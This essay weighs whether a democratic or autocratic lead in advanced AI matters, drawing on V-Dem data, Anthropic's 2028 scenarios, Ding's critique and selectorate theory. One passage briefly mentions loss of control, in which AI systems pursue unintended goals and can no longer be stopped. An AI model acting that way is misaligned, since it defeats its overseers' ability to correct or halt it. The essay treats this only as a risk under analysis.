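# Does it matter whether a democracy or an autocracy leads in advanced AI?

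## What is being compared, and where the competition stands

Whether it matters if a democracy or an autocracy leads in advanced artificial intelligence is disputed in AI governance, and most people who argue about it have the United States and China in mind. In an April post on the forum LessWrong, *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, Tomás B. (2025) asked whether anyone had justified the common assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people) would be better under the US government than under the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). He attributed the assumption to Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He thought the race was probably a mistake, but granted for the sake of argument that an AGI would serve the national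 interest of the power that built it. As a citizen of neither country, he wanted to know how an outsider would live under each.

His title compares a party with a government. The competition also involves two states, two political systems and the companies that build the models, and an answer about one of these may not hold for the others.

### Regime types and how V-Dem measures them

Regime type is the way a state chooses and restrains its rulers. In a democracy, the rulers can lose power in fair elections. A liberal democracy also has courts, a legislature and a press that restrain the rulers between elections. An autocracy is any state whose rulers cannot lose power in fair elections, whether it holds no real elections or unfair ones.

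The classifications used most below come from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project with an institute at the University of Gothenburg. Each year it asks country experts, typically five or more per item, to score matters such as media censorship or the legislature's willingness to investigate the executive. V-Dem combines the answers into indices from 0 to 1. Its Liberal Democracy Index covers the quality of elections and related freedoms, checks on the executive, and the rule of law. Other organisations use different criteria. Freedom House rates political rights and civil liberties, and the Economist Intelligence Unit also counts political participation and political culture, as Pew Research Center notes in comparing them.

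Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, use the V-Dem data to sort countries into four categories:

- A closed autocracy has no multiparty elections for the executive, and lacks basics such as freedom of expression.
- An electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections, but without enough freedom or fairness for the opposition to have a proper chance.
- An electoral democracy has free and fair multiparty elections, with satisfactory suffrage and freedom of expression and association.
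- A liberal democracy adds judicial and legislative constraints on the executive, civil liberties and equality before the law.

At the end of 2025, the countries that matter most to the AI debate and the five most populous members of the European Union stood as follows.

| Country | Category | Liberal Democracy Index | Rank of 179 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Liberal democracy (borderline) | 0.80 | 9 |
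| Germany | Liberal democracy | 0.78 | 15 |
| Spain | Liberal democracy | 0.74 | 21 |
| Poland | Electoral democracy | 0.64 | 36 |
| Italy | Liberal democracy (borderline) | 0.64 | 37 |
| United States | Electoral democracy (borderline liberal) | 0.57 | 51 |
| India | Electoral autocracy | 0.26 | 105 |
| United Arab Emirates | Closed autocracy | 0.08 | 155 |
| China | Closed autocracy | 0.04 | 171 |

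The categories are cruder than the scores. Poland and Italy, for example, have the same score but different labels. In a commentary printed with the report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators write that the cut-offs are arbitrary, so whether two countries share a label may be a poor guide to how similar they are. A rule that admits "democracies" and excludes "autocracies" will depend on such cut-offs for countries in the middle of the scale, though not for China or the Emirates.

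The United States is a difficult case because Nord and colleagues no longer count it as a liberal democracy, for the first time in over 50 years. Its score fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.75 in 2024 and 0.57 in 2025, when its rank dropped from 20th to 51st. Allowing for measurement error, V-Dem puts the 2025 score between 0.51 and 0.62, still well below the 2024 score. Only 36 of the 25,464 yearly country scores since 1789 show a larger one-year fall. The researchers who object to the categories and find the report's language about a global decline overstated do not dispute the US decline, which they call the big story of the year.

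Nord and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to a decline in media freedom and to Congress's failure to hold the executive accountable. The score for legislative constraints on the executive fell furthest, from 0.86 to 0.61, which they interpret to mean that Congress is now unlikely to investigate illegal or unconstitutional acts by the president. The score for judicial constraints fell much less, from 0.90 to 0.84. V-Dem scores the conduct of elections only in election years, so the 2025 figure is still based on the 2024 vote, which the report calls free and fair. The next elections to be scored will be the midterms in November 2026.

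By this measure the United States is still far closer to Denmark, which has the highest score (0.88), than to China. But the legislature's check on the executive weakened most, and defenders of an American lead rely on it. Someone replying to Tomás B. argued that American checks and balances could stop a person who tried to seize power with an early AGI, and those checks depend largely on an assertive legislature. The decline also makes it harder to describe America as the leader of a democratic camp. Some of the companies that make the most advanced chips and chipmaking machines are in the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan, all of which V-Dem rates as liberal democracies and ranks at least 20 places above the United States.

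### State, regime, government and company

A state is a lasting entity made up of a territory and its people, with an army, a power supply and an industrial base. Its regime is the set of rules that determine who governs and who can stop them. Its current government is whoever holds office under those rules. AI companies are distinct from all three, since the state can tax, regulate or commandeer them but so far does not write their training code.

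People arguing about AI leadership switch between these comparisons without saying so. In the replies to Tomás B., one commenter weighed the character of Xi Jinping against that of Donald Trump, which is a comparison of governments. Another appealed to American constitutional ideals, which belong to the regime, or perhaps to the culture. The first commenter also asked, elsewhere in the thread, whether any Chinese laboratory had published a detailed safety policy or had lost staff who resigned in protest, which are questions about companies. Another reply praised these questions for focusing on the processes that produce Chinese AI rather than on political systems.

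Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for a democratic lead, carefully distinguishes the CCP and other authoritarian governments, which are its concern, from the Chinese people and Chinese AI researchers, for whom it expresses respect. It is less careful to separate regime type from the conduct of particular firms. Part of its evidence for the danger of authoritarian leadership is that Chinese developers publish few safety evaluations and that their models refuse fewer harmful requests. This is evidence about certain firms in one autocracy, and it bears on regime type only if the regime causes this behavior.

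The distinction matters for how long a difference will last. A democracy can replace its government every few years, so a complaint about the present American administration may be out of date by the time transformative AI arrives (AI that changes the economy and the balance of power about as much as the industrial revolution did). In China one party controls both the government and the rules for choosing it, and it is harder for outsiders to tell whether a policy is Xi's own or a feature of the system. A commenter on Tomás B.'s post used this to argue for the American side, saying that the United States will have a couple of chances to change direction before the long-term future is settled, while China may have none.

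### Why two countries cannot isolate the effect of regime type

Suppose that AI developers in China turn out to be less careful than those in the United States. Comparing the two countries would not show how much of that difference regime type causes, because any effect of regime type would fit the comparison if other factors made up the rest of the difference.

China and the United States differ in many ways besides their political systems. China is poorer per person. Its AI developers are behind their American rivals and have much less computing power, which would give developers reasons to skimp on testing under any political system. Its community of researchers who work on catastrophic risks from AI is smaller and younger. The two countries also differ in language and in the recent history of their software industries. Some of these differences may themselves be effects of the political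 system (censorship might be why the safety community is small), in which case it is unclear whether to count them as part of its effect or separately.

Comparing more countries would help, since some autocracies are rich and some democracies follow rather than lead in AI. Studying one country as its regime changes would also help, because its culture and geography stay roughly fixed. The decline of American democracy in 2025 is one such case, though one year is very little time for effects to appear. A third approach is to trace a mechanism, for example by showing that a free press exposed a particular danger that censors elsewhere had hidden.

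Which quantity is needed depends on the decision. Someone choosing between the United States and China as they are can use D directly, whatever its causes, as long as it is likely to last. Someone who wants a general rule, such as whether to build data centres in the Emirates or train models with India, needs r, which cannot be estimated from evidence about China alone.

### The outcomes at stake

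"Worse" can mean several things, and a country might do better on one and worse on another.

Loss of control means that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend and can no longer be stopped. Tomás B. excluded this possibility from the question by assuming an AGI that serves its builder's national interest. One respondent argued that people should first ask whether a country's laboratories are likely to produce an obedient superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task), and only then what the country's leaders would do with it. If neither country's laboratories can produce one, it matters very little which country wins.

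War is another possible outcome, and people disagree about what "China wins" would mean. Panickssery, in *China Derangement Syndrome*, distinguishes a China that conquers Western countries, a China whose wealth and prestige lead others to copy its institutions, and a China that merely becomes safe from being overthrown. He thinks the fear of conquest is unfounded. If China merely became safe, that would be bad news for anyone who hopes to see the CCP fall, but Americans would lose nothing they now have. An American lead large enough to topple the Chinese government would also be dangerous, because that government would have every reason to fear it.

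People who prefer a democratic lead are usually worried about repression and power concentration. Power concentration is the gathering of political, economic or military control in very few hands, which an elected government or a company can also bring about. Much of the harm of repression falls on a regime's own citizens. In the comments on *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse if it did?*, a LessWrong post of June 2026, one participant remarks that authoritarianism is mostly a domestic question. That matters a good deal to Tomás B., who would be a foreigner whichever country led and, unlike American voters, has no vote with which to restrain the US president on his own behalf.

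Commenters in the 2025 thread defended China most warmly on how it would distribute the gains from AI. One expected the CCP to share the wealth from AGI more equally than the United States, where he thought billionaires would keep it. The reply was that Xi has spoken against "welfarism" and prefers industrial investment to household consumption, while American politics could shift fast if ordinary people's economic position changed. Both sides relied only on their reading of current leaders and recent trends, and said little about people in third countries.

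The last point of comparison is long-run values, which some writers think outweigh everything else. If AI makes a regime or a set of values very hard to change for a very long time (lock-in), the values of whoever leads at that moment could shape centuries. The essay *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be* points out that the judgment depends on the standard used. A writer who counts only welfare will judge a CCP-led future less harshly than one who values democracy and human rights for their own sake.

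### The realistic alternatives and the size of the lead

The policies in dispute, chiefly American limits on the sale of advanced chips, affect how many months the best AI systems in the United States are ahead of China's, or the reverse. People rarely face a choice between AGI in one country and AGI in the other. A commenter on Tomás B.'s post better described the choice as one between "AGI in the US, and in China 6-12 months later" and the same outcome with China three to six months behind. Anthropic frames its two scenarios for 2028 in much the same way. In one, the democracies are 12 to 24 months ahead, and in the other, China is at or near the frontier and may even overtake them.

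The value of leading depends on what the leader can do with a year or so. The essayist Gwern, in *Winning arms races*, supposes that the United States gets AGI a year or two before China and asks those who favour racing, "Then what?" A former member of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, in *Contain and verify the endgame of US-China AI competition*, likewise holds that being first, even safely, leaves a complicated endgame. One possible reply is that even a short lead might bring a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority for the leader to impose its will on all rivals. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* rejects this, arguing that AI development has no finish line and that competitors will replicate what the leader does. It notes that the American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, twice the longest lead that Anthropic hopes for. Anthropic also says there is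 no finish line, but it expects a lead to grow as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors. If so, a twelve-month lead in 2028 could be worth far more than one in 2024.

Current estimates of the American lead over China are shorter than either side's planning would suggest. In May 2026 Anthropic put the best American systems at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones in model intelligence, and called such estimates necessarily uncertain. Asia Society's commentary, which cites market data from April 2026, puts the gap between frontier models at two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14 months. Both sources are advocates in the dispute over chip controls. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and wants tighter controls, while Asia Society's commentary cites the narrowing gap as a reason to doubt that controls can preserve the American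 lead.

A lag given in months also depends on how it is measured. The usual method is to find when an American model first reached a given test score and how much later a Chinese model matched it, so a different test can give a different lag. Comparing only public releases leaves out models that companies hold back. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners in April 2026. It also reports that Chinese laboratories, long known for open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter), now tend to keep their best models private.

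The gap in computing power is much larger. Anthropic cites an analysis of company roadmaps projecting that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce 4% of the total processing performance of its American rival Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Chinese models are still close to American ones, which Anthropic attributes to the skill of Chinese researchers, gaps in the export rules, and distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Anthropic also warns that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster at home and selling them more cheaply abroad. A participant in the June 2026 discussion thought industrial automation might matter more to the outcome than the models, and that China had a better chance there.

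## The case for a democratic lead and the objections to it

American officials and defence contractors began warning of an AI race in 2017, when the State Council announced that it wanted China to be a world leader in AI by 2030. The case for a democratic lead took its present form in 2024, when several people who expected AGI within a few years asked which governments would control it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an investigation critical of the idea, traces much of this history.

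In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed an "entente strategy", an idea he credited to a draft from the research organisation RAND. A coalition of democracies would scale up AI quickly and restrict its rivals' access to chips. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and would offer other countries a share of AI's benefits if they supported its efforts to promote democracy. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes him calling these the stick and the carrot, and comparing the offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology. The coalition would keep growing until it had isolated its worst adversaries, who would then do better to stop competing and take the offer.

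In *Situational Awareness*, from the same year, Aschenbrenner was more martial. He expected the CCP to recognise the importance of AGI, thought the survival of the free world was at stake, and called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power plants. Altman, in a *Washington Post* op-ed that July, presented a choice between an AI future led by the United States and its allies and an authoritarian one. In December, *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) urged the United States to start working hard with its allies to secure a democratic advantage in the most capable models.

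The fullest recent statements of the case for a democratic lead are Amodei's 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* and Anthropic's *2028*. Buchanan and Collins (2026) will add another in November with their book *The Bitter Struggle*. Ben Buchanan was President Biden's special adviser on AI, and Tantum Collins also worked in the White House.

### Five premises

These writers differ in emphasis, but their argument has roughly this form:

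1. **Rules.** The country that leads in AI will shape the rules and norms by which everyone else develops and uses it.
2. **Enforcers.** AI frees autocrats from their dependence on the people who now carry out surveillance and repression for them.
3. **Speed.** A lead in AI turns quickly into military and economic power.
4. **Safety.** A close race makes developers and governments less careful.
5. **Opportunity.** The democracies can obtain a lead of 12 to 24 months, and would use it well.

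Therefore, the democracies should act now to obtain that lead.

The premise about rules has the least evidence behind it and is only a prediction, though a plausible one. Anthropic reasons that the political system in which companies build the most advanced AI will shape how they develop and deploy it. It adds that a country which runs its economy on Chinese data centres gives the CCP influence over its markets.

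Amodei argues that today's autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and that people often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be. He describes four tools that would remove this limit: fully autonomous weapons, AI that reads and interprets all of a population's communications, personalised propaganda, and AI advice on strategy. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications.

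Amodei thinks democracies could also be tempted to abuse AI. Among the actors that worry him, he ranks the CCP first and "democracies competitive in AI" second, ahead of autocracies that only host large data centres and ahead of AI companies such as his own. He would let democracies use AI for defence except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries, which rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he raises the same concern about a democracy's armed forces, since trained soldiers are more likely than a drone army to refuse an unlawful order.

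This mechanism does not fully support the conclusion. An autocracy needs capable AI to automate repression, but it does not need the most capable AI in the world. A two-year American lead would only delay the Chinese government's use of a given system for repression by two years. Amodei partly concedes this when he writes that each state could still repress its own population even under a balance of power. An American lead helps people in China only if the coalition uses it to contain the CCP or to bargain with it, as the entente strategy proposes. The risk of automated repression is a better argument for keeping chips from autocracies indefinitely than for being a year or two ahead of them.

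It also mostly concerns people in China. The essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* calls it strange that Amodei wants to help arm the United States against a government whose most likely victims, by his account, are its own citizens. His answer depends on how quickly AI gives one country power over others. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of AI systems that each outthink the best human experts. A state facing this without an equivalent would be like mice at war with humans. Nuclear weapons might not protect it, since AI could perhaps find its submarines or disable the satellites that warn of a launch. Because each generation of AI can help build the next, whoever is ahead at that point may be very hard to catch.

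Anthropic adds more immediate examples. It says that a government can field a new military capability in weeks, and that the Chinese army is already buying DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Its other example is Mythos Preview, a model that can find weaknesses in software and chain them into an attack without human help. Firefox's makers used Mythos to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic says that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the CCP would have been the first able to use it against American infrastructure.

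The safety argument is that companies with a rival close behind will release models sooner and test them less, and that governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic again cites the scarcity of published safety evaluations from Chinese developers, only 3 of the 13 leading ones having published any as of 2025. This does not show that a close race made anyone careless. Others, including the physicist Max Tegmark, think the race itself is the danger, whoever wins. Tegmark calls an AGI race a "suicide race".

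Anthropic gives more concrete grounds for thinking a long lead is attainable, because it can identify specific ways Chinese companies get access to restricted American chips. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. According to the *Financial Times*, Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres, which is legal because the rules cover the sale of chips but not remote access to them. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close that loophole, but as of May the Senate had not passed the bill. Anthropic cites an estimate that with tighter restrictions, America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. It expects this advantage to compound, since more computing power allows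 more experiments, which lead to better algorithms.

It is uncertain whether democracies would use such a lead well. Amodei calls it a buffer that could let them build AI more carefully. In GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*, Buchanan similarly proposes that the United States build a lead over China and then use it to put safety first. He does not expect this to happen automatically. According to the summary of an earlier interview, ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, computing power gives the United States "time, not safety". *The Bitter Struggle*, according to its publisher, treats the contest with autocracy as a lesser challenge than the conflict that AI will force within democracies, between security and liberty and between speed and caution.

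The record so far is discouraging. Amodei himself writes that American policymakers have largely rejected even chip controls and modest regulation. On September 12, 2026, he called on his own industry to slow down. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026) recounts that when a reporter asked President Trump about this the next day, he replied that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there, because "whoever wins AI wins". This is one government's answer, but Anthropic's target date is 2028 and Trump's term runs until January 2029, so his government would decide how to use the lead.

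Pursuing a lead could also be dangerous in itself. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, co-wrote *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*. Three months later, he, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang argued that a state that openly sought a monopoly on superintelligence would provoke its rivals into sabotage, including attacks on data centres. Schmidt's two positions are compatible if the lead stays modest. They are harder to reconcile with Amodei's hope that a coalition with predominance in AI could contain autocracies and limit what they do to their own people.

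### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic uses its two scenarios, both set in 2028, to show how these premises would work together. It expects transformative AI to have arrived by then. It says countries compete on four fronts: the intelligence of their models, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and resilience (political stability during the economic transition). It thinks intelligence matters most.

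In the first scenario, Washington has closed the loopholes in its chip controls and curbed distillation. The United States has the long lead that Anthropic wants, and it is growing. A breakthrough that American laboratories release in 2028 does not reach China until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use that time to set norms. Chinese AI companies sell to only a narrow group of autocracies. Defenders in democracies use the best models to secure their networks, and CCP hackers lose access they once had. The lead attracts allies and talent, which extend it further, and gives the United States leverage to seek Beijing's cooperation on AI governance and trade.

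In the second scenario, Washington has left the loopholes open or relaxed the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones, and Beijing has pushed them into industry, the army and the security services faster than the democracies have deployed their slightly better models. Chinese hackers have got further into critical infrastructure in most countries. Huawei and Alibaba run data centres across the poorer parts of the world, using older chips and cheap models that are good enough.

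In the second scenario, the gap in model intelligence is about what Anthropic says it is today, and China gains through faster adoption. The harm therefore depends heavily on whether an autocracy is better at putting AI to use.

### Ding's reply and the dispute about speed

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks it is not. In *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter from the weeks after Anthropic's paper, he disputes seven of the paper's assumptions. He researches how general-purpose technologies (those, like electricity, that most industries can use) affect the balance of power between states. He has studied more than ten and found that they spread slowly. Electrification took decades to change armies, and it did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics, and very little through spectacular new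 weapons.

Ding traces the claim that armies can field new AI "in weeks" to a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where a cycle of weapons development and testing does now take only weeks. He thinks people have exaggerated the role of AI in the drones used there. He also describes an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any of the code by hand. They had to redesign their own jobs around supervising AI agents, and for a time they spent every Friday cleaning up bad output. If three engineers had to reorganise this much, an army or an economy will need far longer to adapt.

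Whether chip controls are good policy depends heavily on how soon AI affects national power. The controls give China a reason to develop its own chip industry and to build supply chains that future controls cannot reach. These drawbacks hardly matter if the next two years decide the contest, but if AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, they matter a lot and the controls also achieve less.

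On adoption, Ding cites his research on what he calls China's diffusion deficit. Alibaba and others sell excellent cloud computing services, but Chinese businesses are half as likely as American ones to use cloud computing. He also finds that China lags well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and personnel between its military and civilian industry, despite an official policy of fusing them.

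The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion piece that also opposes the race framing, reaches the opposite conclusion about adoption. It cites China's share of the world's new industrial robots (more than half), the over 100 million daily users of ByteDance's chatbot Doubao, and the 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models. But a country of 1.4 billion people can have many chatbot users while most of its firms barely change how they work, and many of the people downloading Qwen are outside China. Ding's measure, cloud adoption, is closer to what matters for productivity, though cloud computing is an older technology and Chinese firms may take up AI faster. Buchanan and Collins partly side with Anthropic, in that they think democracies are failing to deploy the AI they invent.

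Ding also rejects the choice between two futures. He has written about AI surveillance for years and takes it seriously, but he thinks it is a big leap from China keeping pace in AI to repression becoming entrenched worldwide. He quotes two scholars of internet governance, Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who compare this fear with the American hope that the internet would spread democracy. The internet did not liberate China, Russia or Iran, and they see no more reason to expect Chinese infrastructure to make governments repressive if they were not already inclined that way. Their argument counts directly against the premise about rules.

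The two futures also depend on a distinction between American AI and Chinese AI, which Ding thinks is fanciful. The American start-up Perplexity lets subscribers use Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It also used to offer a version of R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, that it had trained further to remove the censorship, so the country that built the model did not determine the values that reached the user. The supply chain for chips is much easier to divide by country, though, which is why Anthropic concentrates on chips rather than models.

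Some of his objections are weaker. He mocks Anthropic for moving the arrival of transformative AI from 2026 to 2028, but after the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Anthropic had said it would arrive possibly in 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030, a range that includes 2028. He grants that the worry about a Chinese Mythos has some merit, because Chinese law requires firms to report software vulnerabilities to the government. But he says the law is vague about who must report what, and he doubts that AI will help attackers more than defenders.

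The main counter-reply to Ding is a comment on his own post from a reader who admires his book. The reader objects that, apart from one sentence, Ding dismisses the possibility that AI systems will do the work of improving AI, and that capabilities will therefore improve massively in a short time. Ding concedes in that sentence that this could make AI different from earlier technologies, and his only evidence that it won't is the OpenAI experiment. None of the technologies in his historical sample could do research on its own successor. According to Amodei in June 2026, AI models already write most of the code at major AI companies, so diffusion has been very fast in the industry where it would matter most for a runaway lead.

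Amodei has responded to the point about diffusion, though in a passage about jobs. He accepts that some firms will take years to adopt AI, but he thinks slow diffusion will only delay AI's effects. He observes that businesses are adopting AI faster than they adopted any earlier technology, and he expects start-ups to displace the slow firms.

Part of the disagreement disappears if we consider the uses of AI separately. Hackers can use a much better model the week they get it, without waiting for other organisations to change. Logistics, weapons production and economic growth depend on thousands of organisations changing how they work, so Ding's history is a good guide to them unless AI becomes able to do the reorganising too. Anthropic's strongest example, Mythos, is a case of hacking. The company's claims about the wider military balance hold only if Ding is wrong or AI improves as fast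 as Amodei expects.

### The charge of self-interest

Critics also argue that AI companies promote the idea of a race because they profit from it. Transformer collects many examples. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Wang, who then ran Scale AI, published a full-page advertisement telling the president that America must win the "AI war". Scale had received a $249 million defence contract in 2022. In 2017, Altman told intelligence officials that China had begun a Manhattan Project for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up; one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. When California considered a bill in 2024 to require safety tests, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign website warning that the bill would let China take the lead. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after publishing his essay, which now reportedly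 manages more than $1.5 billion.

The article draws on a forthcoming paper co-written by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the race towards a decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" and fears that this fiction could bring about a real race. This criticism includes a factual claim about China as well as a charge about motives. The Chinese government's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on spreading applications through industry and never mentions AGI or superintelligence. Beijing also has not tried to centralise computing power, which a state-led AGI project would require. This is good evidence that the Chinese state is not sprinting for AGI, but weaker evidence that China will not get there, because the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba all say they are pursuing AGI, and a government can take over what its companies have built.

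If a company would warn about China whether or not the warning were true, its warning is very weak evidence, but its motives don't make its reasons any worse. Suspicion is therefore most warranted for claims that only the company can check, such as how fast its unreleased models are improving or how many fraudulent accounts Chinese laboratories have opened to copy them. There is much less need for it with chip production or the number of published safety evaluations, which anyone can count. Interests also affect which arguments people hear. Ding remarks that many of those best qualified to criticise Anthropic's paper work for Anthropic or hope to, so the scarcity of expert criticism is only weak evidence that the paper is right.

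Many of the parties to this dispute have a stake in it, and their interests do not all favour one policy. Anthropic wants to tighten the chip controls, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the controls misguided and says that America wins by sharing its technology. Both appeal to the competition with China. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, sets aside the merits of Anthropic's proposals and complains that a technology company has no business advising on foreign policy. Anthropic similarly dismisses Chinese officials who call the controls futile, on the grounds that they are probably trying to influence Washington. Ding answers the complaint that Chinese firms copy American models partly by recalling that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had pirated books. The complaint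 may be hypocritical, but it could still be true. Transformer discloses that its own main funder has also financed RAND and has close links with Anthropic.

### Which premises evidence could settle

Four of the five premises are empirical, and so is half of the fifth. Researchers could test the premise about rules by looking at countries that bought their networks or AI systems from China or the United States, and comparing how their laws and treatment of dissidents changed afterwards with the changes in similar countries that bought elsewhere. For the premise about enforcers, they could study how often soldiers or police have stopped a ruler by refusing orders, and whether regimes with better surveillance need fewer soldiers and police. If refusals have rarely mattered, AI removes less of a safeguard than Amodei fears.

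Who is right about speed depends on two measurements. The first is how long armies, security services and ordinary firms take to put a newly released capability into routine use, counted the same way in both countries. The second is how much AI is accelerating AI research, which could make the historical record irrelevant. Both will become clearer within a few years, but that may be too late for a policy whose supporters believe 2026 is decisive.

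Testing whether a close race makes developers careless would require comparing the same developers when rivals were near and when they were far behind. American companies also race one another, so a wider gap with China might change their behaviour very little. The easiest claim to check is that a lead of 12 to 24 months is attainable. If Washington closes the loopholes and the gap stays at a few months, Anthropic is wrong about what is keeping China close.

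Evidence can only partly settle whether a lead would be used well. How governments behaved when they led in earlier technologies is relevant, as is what the United States does with the months-long lead it has now. But people can agree on those facts and still disagree about whether a coalition should use superior weapons and the promise of medicine and growth to push other states towards democracy. Amodei regards that as the purpose of the lead, but a citizen of one of those states might disagree, even if they would like to live in a democracy.

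## What restrains rulers, and what AI does to those restraints

People who favour a democratic lead expect democratic governments to behave better, at least towards their own citizens. Selectorate theory, from political science, explains why they might without assuming that democratic leaders are better people. According to the theory, all rulers want to stay in office, and how they treat the public depends on how many supporters they need to stay there.

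### Why the number of supporters matters

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) describes a political system by the sizes of two groups. The selectorate (S) is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition (W) is the smallest group within the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a democracy, S is the electorate and W is very roughly half of it. In a one-party state, W may be a few hundred generals and officials, even if millions vote in rigged elections.

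A ruler can spend money on public goods, which benefit everyone (clean water, honest courts, disease control), or on private goods, which go only to members of the coalition (cash, contracts, permission to take bribes). Suppose a country has a million people and its ruler has $100 million a year to spend. Every $1 million spent on clean water is worth $3 to each inhabitant, so spending the whole budget on water gives each person $300 worth of benefit.

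- If the ruler needs 1,000 supporters, he can divide the money among them and give each $100,000. They would much rather have that than $300 worth of water, so he pays them off.
- If he needs 500,000 supporters, dividing the money gives each of them only $200. They would rather have the water, so he provides it.

The two options are equally good for supporters when the coalition has about 333,000 members. In both cases, the water is worth $300 million to the country, three times its cost. But the first ruler has no reason to count the benefit to the other 999,000 people. Real rulers provide a mixture of private and public goods, and the theory predicts that the public share will rise with W.

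The size of the coalition also affects how much the ruler can keep for himself. Suppose the selectorate has 900,000 people, supporters look one year ahead, and a challenger promises this year's entire budget to the 1,000 people who help him take over. Once secure, the challenger will choose a lasting coalition from the whole selectorate, so each of the 1,000 has a 1 in 900 chance of still being in it next year. They would get $100,000 each now and then almost certainly nothing. The incumbent can beat this offer by paying them slightly over $50,000 each this year and next, which lets him keep nearly half the budget.

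A ruler who needs 500,000 people has no such hold on them, because anyone who defects will still drink the water next year, so he has to match the challenger's offer in full. According to a review of the theory for the Independent Institute, members of a small coalition are loyal because they have a lot to lose, while a large coalition makes everyone better off except the leader, whose job is less secure.

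Protection against an AI disaster is also a public good, so the theory predicts that democracies will spend more on it. But in the example, the 1,000 insiders will prefer protection to money if it is worth more than $100,000 to each of them, as protection from being killed presumably is. A small elite therefore has good reason to fear a loss of control that would kill everyone, though it has much less reason to worry about AI that puts millions of people out of work or about an accident in a distant province.

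Foreigners are not part of any ruler's coalition. If the ruler spent another $10 million to extend the water pipes to a neighbouring country, he would gain no supporters, however many he needed at home. Under the theory, foreigners have a reason to prefer a democratic leader only if that leader's voters care about them, or if harm done abroad would also hurt those voters. In practice, democracies might treat foreigners better or worse than the theory implies.

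The evidence for the theory is contested. *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003) claimed that most of democracy's effects come from the size of the winning coalition. Clarke and Stone, in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (2008), objected that the statistical technique behind this claim left out relevant variables and so biased the results. Bueno de Mesquita and his coauthors, who developed the theory, accepted the criticism of their technique but maintained that coalition size still predicts what governments provide.

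A later test, *Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, 2023), found that public goods and freedoms decline the longer a leader stays in power, while the share of spending on private rewards rises. Long tenure had a smaller effect than coalition size. Two of the three researchers helped invent the theory, so this is not independent confirmation. If they are right, though, term limits would be useful in addition to elections.

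### What rulers need from everyone else

Rulers also depend on people who have no say in choosing them. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, officials can stall, and workers can strike. A ruler who lives on taxes also needs an economy to tax. A government facing a revolution can restrict freedom of assembly and information, which makes it harder for revolutionaries to organise, or it can appease people with more public goods. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* that the choice depends partly on where the government's revenue comes from. The freedoms that help people organise also help them work and trade, so restricting them reduces tax revenue. A government that lives on oil or foreign aid loses much less revenue.

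*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, argues that AI could weaken this dependence at several points. Amodei worries about autocrats who no longer need human enforcers. The report adds that rulers, including those in democracies, may also stop needing officials and ordinary workers. If robots can run the power stations, a general strike puts little pressure on the government. If the government can live on taxes from a few AI companies, it has less reason to care whether citizens prosper, much as oil-rich governments do now.

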